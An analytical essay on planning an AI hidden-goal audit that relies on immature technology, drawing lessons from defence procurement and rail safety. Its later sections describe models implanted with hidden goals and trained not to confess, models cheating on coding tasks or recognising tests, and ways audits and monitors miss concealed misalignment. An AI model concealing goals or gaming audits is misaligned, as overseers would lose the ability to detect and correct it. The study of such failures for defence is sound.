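GAO's comparison also cannot separate the effect of immature technology from the effect of ambition. Suppose that ambitious programmes overrun by 40% and modest ones by 5%, whether or not their technology is mature. If 80% of the programmes with immature technology are ambitious, but only 20% of those with mature technology are, the average overruns will be 33% and 12%. The gap would look like strong evidence that immature technology causes overruns, although ambition accounts for all of it.

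McNicol's data have the opposite weakness. His analysis accounts for buying rules, the funding climate before and after a programme starts, and how long the programme lasts, but not the readiness of its technology, so it cannot show that readiness is unimportant. Scarce money may even harm programmes partly by leaving their technology immature, as the Army panel thought, if managers skip prototypes to save money.

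The closest thing to a test of GAO's view came in 1969, when the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, introduced a "fly before you buy" policy that required programmes to mature their critical technologies before full development. Average growth in unit cost then halved, from about 74% to 37%, mainly because extreme overruns became less common. But Packard also stopped using contracts that fixed the price of development and production in advance, and McNicol credits that change with a substantial part of the improvement. The share of programmes cancelled did not fall. It was 12.5% for those begun in 1965–69 and 15.1% for those begun in the 1970s, when money was also tight.

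The evidence supports GAO's advice to start with mature technology more strongly as a way to limit cost and delay than as a way to avoid cancellation. Mature technology probably makes extreme overruns less likely, and engineers who still have to invent a part will struggle to predict when they can deliver it. But a programme with mature technology can still lose its funding or its purpose, as the Booker did. Settling the question would require comparing equally ambitious programmes that began under the same funding conditions but with technology at different levels of readiness.

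### Why safety components are easy to cut

Neither McNicol nor the Army panel separated safety components from other equipment, so the case that safety components are especially vulnerable rests on reasoning and individual examples. Safety components prevent harm, so their absence can be hard to notice. If a railway cancels new locomotives, it soon has too few trains, but if it cancels an automatic brake, the trains run as before until one crashes.

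Suppose a component would prevent an accident that has a 2% chance of happening each year. A manager who cancels the component and stays in the job for four years has a 92% chance of seeing no accident, while the savings are certain and appear in the next budget. If no accident happens, the manager can honestly report that nothing went wrong, and a successor may treat those four years as evidence that the component was unnecessary.

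A safety component is also easier to cut if the system it protects can run without it. Missile defence continued with the old kill vehicles, and OpenAI continued to release models after it closed the Superalignment team. By contrast, the light vehicles in Future Combat Systems were designed to rely on the network and active protection. The Army could not drop these and keep the vehicles, because the crews would have had too little armour.

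A safety component may have no fallback if the system can run without it. GPS cannot operate without a ground control system, so the Space Force had to keep the old one working while it waited for the replacement, OCX. Managers face no such pressure when a system can run without its safety component. They can go without both the component and a substitute, and may not notice the difference for years.

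Public attention can protect a safety measure for a while, especially after a disaster. The train control bill became law a few weeks after the Chatsworth crash. In January 2026 the House voted to keep funding the rule on impaired drivers, which bereaved families support. But that funding is a small sum for a regulator, and the vote did not test whether Congress or carmakers would pay for the devices themselves.

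### Positive train control as a test

If this reasoning is right, positive train control should have been easy to delay or drop, because trains could run without it and it cost far more than its estimated safety benefits. Most railways operated without automatic train control for almost 40 years after investigators first called for it.

The 2008 law changed the result by making train services depend on the equipment. A railway that missed the deadline would have to pay fines or stop running trains on the affected lines. Cancelling the brakes to save money would also disrupt the service that passengers and customers paid for. The law also kept railways from dropping the brakes in a bad year.

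The link depended on the threat of enforcement, which Congress withdrew in 2015 and the regulator maintained in 2020, when few railways were still behind. The link also depended on the railways already understanding the technology, since a strict law could not have made an inaccurate alcohol sensor work.

Anthropic's 2023 policy created a similar link by forbidding the company to train or release a dangerous model without the matching safeguards. The safeguards that Anthropic knew how to build were ready when it first needed them, in May 2025. The company removed the link for the policy's higher levels, whose safeguards it did not know how to build.

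## Planning an AI safety layer that relies on a future capability

GAO advises programmes to start only with mature technology. An AI developer who followed that advice strictly would have nothing to use against some dangers, such as a model that behaves well in testing but pursues a hidden harmful goal once people rely on it. CeSIA's *AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, puts most of the alignment solutions it discusses at "very low" readiness levels. The UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

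Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and correcting misaligned models, argues that developers can't count on having time to wait for a mature remedy. A full understanding of alignment could take many years, and companies are competing with few rules to restrain them. Waiting also delays any benefits from the models, including for safety research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that human researchers may be too few and too slow to finish the work in time.

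These are good reasons to fund a future capability, but weaker reasons to build a dangerous model on the assumption that the capability will arrive. Anthropic concedes that its approach largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety.

Suppose a developer expects to have a much more capable model in about two years. The developer wants an automated audit to detect any hidden harmful goal before release, but no existing audit is good enough.

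### Naming the capability and testing for it

The developer first has to define the missing capability specifically enough that someone could later show it had not been achieved. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) gives Anthropic's goal that by 2027 interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, should "reliably detect most model problems". That is a reasonable ambition but a poor requirement, because people could argue indefinitely about what "reliably", "most" and "problems" mean.

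A usable version for the audit might require an AI investigator, given a finished model and a week of computing time, either to identify the model's hidden goal or to report that it has none. The developer can then measure how many hidden goals the investigator finds and how many harmless models it wrongly flags.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test. The researchers trained copies of an open model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models.

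The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questioned each copy at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing agent | 30.9% |
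| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents. It helped much less on models that had learned from conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when those models were trained more strongly not to confess. A model that picked up a harmful goal by accident would probably be more like the models that learned from conversations, because its training would have rewarded the behaviour without describing it.

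Several tools also produced accurate clues when the researchers tried them separately but did not help the investigator. The investigator neglected the tools, could not pick the clues out of the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. The developer should therefore test the whole audit, for the same reason that SDA needed to test its laser terminals in pairs.

A success rate of 58% would be a weak basis for release. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit finds 58% of such goals with no false alarms, passing the audit lowers that chance only to 4.5%. An audit that found 95% would lower it to 0.6%. The real audit might be worse than its score suggests. All 56 models had something to find, so the test didn't measure false alarms on harmless models, and an investigator with ten guesses might make as many as ten false accusations against one.

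An audit would have to succeed on 59 out of 59 independent test models to show, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 95% of hidden goals. Showing a 99% rate with the same confidence would take 299 out of 299. The 56 AuditBench models provide far fewer than 56 independent tests, because they share 14 behaviours and one original model.

The people who build the test models should also try to defeat the checks. Anthropic proposes a red team that knows every check in advance and tries to produce a misaligned model that passes them all. If the team succeeds, the checks are inadequate, but its failure is only indirect evidence that they work, since there are many kinds of misaligned model the team did not think of. Withstanding the red team is therefore a minimum requirement for the checks, and it leaves open whether goals that researchers implant resemble goals that arise by accident.

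### Rating the audit's readiness

The audit could be placed at level 4 on the standard scale, because the investigator, its tools and the target work together in a laboratory. It could also be placed at level 7, which is a prototype in real conditions, because developers already audit real models before release. For example, before releasing Claude 3.7, Anthropic found signs that the model was cheating on coding tasks and partly corrected the problem.

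Using a safety measure in real conditions normally reveals its failures, as when a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire, but this may not be true of AI audits. If an audit passes a model with a hidden goal, the developer sees the same result as for a harmless model, perhaps for years. An auditing method can therefore build up a long operational record without anyone learning how much it misses.

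Researchers have proposed several adaptations of the scale to AI. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists variants for algorithms, machine learning and human users, among others. Three are useful here, though none fits well.

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, rate a system by its weakest part and expect projects to move down the readiness scale as well as up. Under their scheme, any change to a system in use returns it to level 7 or lower. If the model under audit counts as part of the system, each new model would send the audit back too. This rule is inconvenient, but for a planner whose target keeps changing, it is the most valuable one in any of these schemes.

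For military AI, Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, add five gates: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data and human readiness. They point out that an AI system can reach readiness level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. But their alignment gate is circular when the technology being assessed is itself an alignment test. A system would pass the gate if extensive testing showed no violations, but the developer of an audit still needs to find out whether testing can show that.

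*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) combines three earlier schemes into one scale. Test conditions determine a project's starting level, and specific weaknesses, such as an undefined target or doubtful rights to the data, limit how high it can be rated. The rating also depends on how broad a claim the developers make. An audit that claims to find any hidden harmful goal, based on evidence from 14 implanted behaviours, would be at about level 3. A narrower audit for cheating on coding tests could be several levels higher.

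Their scale is meant for rating projects from written descriptions, so an unmentioned weakness doesn't affect the rating. That is too generous for a safety layer. If a report on an audit omits the rate of false alarms, the rating should fall. Vasquez and colleagues also cite case studies in which commercial products at level 9 on the standard scale scored as low as 1 on an AI-specific one, so a score means very little unless its scale is named.

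The developer also needs to rate the readiness of the methods used in the audit and those that might replace it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts to describe how developed such methods are. It does not assign readiness levels, so the levels below are rough judgements based on its descriptions.

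| Method | Present use | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's actions | Established, but insufficient alone | 8–9 for obviously harmful actions |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The most informative signal at present | 7–8, and likely to fall |
| Simple probes that classify a model's internal signals | Starting to enter production for some purposes | 7 for narrow tasks |
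| Advanced interpretability | Experimental use in audits | 4–5 |
| Training models to be honest about their own misbehaviour | Mostly early research | 3 |

The highest-rated methods detect visible misbehaviour, while those that might reveal a goal the model has not yet acted on are rated near the bottom. A single average would hide this difference. Another reason for caution is that, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch*, many so-called AI breakthroughs are just much-cited papers or good results on particular benchmarks.

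### Estimating the two dates

Few developers have published estimates of both when a safety layer will be ready and when the threat it addresses will arrive, but Amodei did so in the 2025 essay. He bet that a reliable "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, would be ready within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

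On those dates, the full layer could be three years late or more. Amodei suggested that democracies use part of their lead over China to give interpretability more time, and hoped for a lead of one or two years. A lead of that length would cover only part of a three-year gap. But the comparison is rough, because "as soon as" gives only the early end of a range.

A planner needs the whole range of possible dates for both the audit and the danger. In this example, the developer expects the audit in 18 months, with a standard deviation of 9 months, and the danger in 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months. Both dates follow a normal distribution, so each has about a two-thirds chance of falling within one standard deviation of its expected date.

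The audit is six months ahead on average. If the two dates are independent, the standard deviation of the gap between them is √(9² + 6²), or 10.8 months, and the audit has a 29% chance of coming second.

The dates are unlikely to be independent, because more capable AI would both improve the investigator and bring the danger closer. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap falls to √(9² + 6² − 2 × 0.5 × 9 × 6), or 7.9 months. The table also includes the case where the developer expects the audit in 30 months instead of 18.

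| Expected date of the audit | Correlation between the dates | Chance that the audit is late | Average delay if it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | 0 | 29% | 7 months |
| Month 18 | 0.5 | 22% | 5 months |
| Month 30 | 0 | 71% | 11 months |
| Month 30 | 0.5 | 78% | 9 months |

Shared progress makes lateness less likely in the first pair of rows and more likely in the second. When general AI progress moves both dates forward together, whichever was first tends to stay first. The order changes only if something affects one date more than the other, such as a discovery that improves audits without also speeding up the dangerous model, and shared progress makes that less likely. On these assumptions, the argument that AI progress will take care of safety by speeding up safety research is reassuring only about layers that are already ahead.

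By the same arithmetic, for a 90% chance of being in time, the developer would have to expect the audit about 14 months before the danger if the dates are independent, or 10 months with the correlation. A six-month margin is well short of either.

The example also assumes that the audit will work eventually. If there is a 20% chance that nobody can ever make it work, the chance of having no audit when the danger arrives rises from 29% to 43%.

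### How AI dates move

Military planners can be surprised by an enemy's progress, but a new missile usually takes years to build and test. Advances in AI can change the expected date of a threat within months. The AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen to less than five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

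Suppose the danger in the example is three such doublings away. If each doubling takes eight months, the danger arrives in month 24, as the developer expected. If each takes five months, it arrives in month 15, three months before the expected audit date. The chance that the audit is late rises from 29% to 61%, even though the audit team has missed no deadlines. Amodei (2026) described a similar surprise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The developer should therefore revise the threat date whenever a new model appears, which may be several times a year.

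A second difference, which favours the developer, is that an AI company can postpone its own model, whereas a missile defence agency cannot postpone an enemy's missile. Holding the model back for six months would reduce the chance of a late audit from 29% to 13%. This reduces only the danger from that company's model, because it does not delay rivals' models.

The capability may also come from elsewhere, as ARIA expected when it cancelled its award. The investigator in AuditBench was a small model, and a more capable one might do better with the same tools. But the model being audited would also be improving, and might conceal its goal better.

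The developer should spend the audit's budget on things that commercial progress is unlikely to supply. Companies have strong reasons to build better AI agents, but much less reason to build hundreds of models with known hidden goals and harmless ones for comparison. Without these models, nobody can tell whether a better agent makes a better auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and their investigator, which the developer could build on.

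### When readiness falls

AI oversight that works now may not keep working, because it depends on properties of models that developers did not deliberately secure. For example, current models do much of their complex reasoning in readable text and have a limited ability to game tests. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues identify more than 20 ways in which such properties could erode. Some models already recognise tests and change their behaviour, which threatens the validity of some alignment audits. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's December report, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

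Developers do not routinely track many of these properties, and UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some of the loss could therefore go unnoticed. A readiness rating for an audit should therefore expire, most simply when the next model arrives. The developer can then implant known goals in copies of that model and check whether the audit still finds them.

Repeated audits can also let a misaligned model through. Under Anthropic's approach, a team that finds signs of misalignment looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. Suppose the team has misunderstood the cause, so every attempt produces a misaligned model, and the audit catches 90% of them. If the audit's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 65%. If a model passed after several failures, the team might think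 it had solved the problem.

Anthropic acknowledges this risk. It thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks it lists might safely go through the cycle thousands of times, but that a handful of attempts could be too many with only two or three checks. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts it makes before it has to explain the failures, and by keeping one check out of the cycle for use only on the final model.

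### Choosing the fallback

The fallback has to work now and must not fail for the same reason as the audit. Anthropic proposes monitoring after release as a second line of defence. But if the audit fails because the model conceals its intentions in its written reasoning, a monitor that reads the same reasoning could fail too.

Monitoring only the model's actions avoids that dependence, but it tends to miss subtle harm, such as an error in safety research. A reasonable fallback would therefore limit the release to uses where people can recognise and reverse a harmful action, with a monitor that can block actions in the meantime. If no valuable use meets those conditions, the fallback is to postpone the release.

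In the two-date example, if the dates are independent, a fallback that the developer could sustain for a year would cover the gap in about 95% of cases, while one designed for three months would fail in about one in five. The developer also has to keep its existing tests, and the people who run them, until the new audit has passed its own tests, or it would repeat the Army's mistake with armour.

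### Fixing the gate

A gate on release alone would come too late, because a model with a hidden goal could do harm inside the company, where it may write code and help to train its successor. In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments at the start of training, at the start of internal use and before release. They would also impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Such a wait would give the auditors a fixed period to work in.

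For the illustrative audit, the gates might look like this:

| When | Evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | The audit finds half the goals in the hardest test models and rarely accuses harmless ones | The developer funds a different method and prepares the fallback for full use |
| Month 15 | In a blind test, it finds 59 goals out of 59 and accuses none of 59 harmless models | The release plan assumes the fallback |
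| Before internal use of the new model | It finds goals implanted in copies of that model, and none in the original | The model stays in a restricted environment |
| Before release | The method kept out of the training cycle also finds nothing | The developer uses the fallback |

The first two gates are set before the expected readiness date so that any bad news comes early, which did not happen with the Redesigned Kill Vehicle.

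Many results will be ambiguous. Anthropic would act on a warning sign if it convinced well-informed experts that the model had a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. It says these judgements must also account for competition, and that a developer should investigate more deeply if it has assurances that others are not already taking much greater risks. That may be realistic, but the standard then loosens as rivals become more careless. A developer that wants a binding standard has to decide in advance that an inconclusive result counts as a failure, and write down any exception it would make for competition.

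The person who decides should not also be responsible for launching the product on time. Within a company, the decision could go to a board committee that receives the results directly from the auditors. Amodei's proposals go further and would let public authorities block training or release if a model lacked the safeguards its capabilities required. An outside authority would be harder to pressure, but it would depend on the same immature audit for its evidence. The power to block a model is useful only if somebody can tell the regulator when to use it, which has been the difficulty with the car sensors since 2021.

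### Protecting the budget

To avoid repeating OpenAI's vague promise to its Superalignment team, the developer should state how many processor hours the audit will get each quarter and let an outside evaluator confirm that the team has received them. The fallback and the test models need separate budgets, because a team under pressure to finish the audit will be tempted to take money from both.

A company can reassign staff as easily as processors. Mynavi News reports that the first few dozen employees Anthropic moved to safety and related work in 2026 came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models. Anthropic would most want these people back the next time it fell behind a competitor.

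In the example, bringing the audit forward by three months reduces the chance that it is late from 29% to 20%, and so does postponing the model by three months. The developer can therefore compare the cost of speeding up the audit with the revenue it would lose by waiting, and choose the cheaper option or combine the two.

The audit team's budget would be safest if cutting it also delayed the product, as the rail law did for train services. A developer could adopt a rule that delays the release by a month for every month the team does not receive its full allocation.
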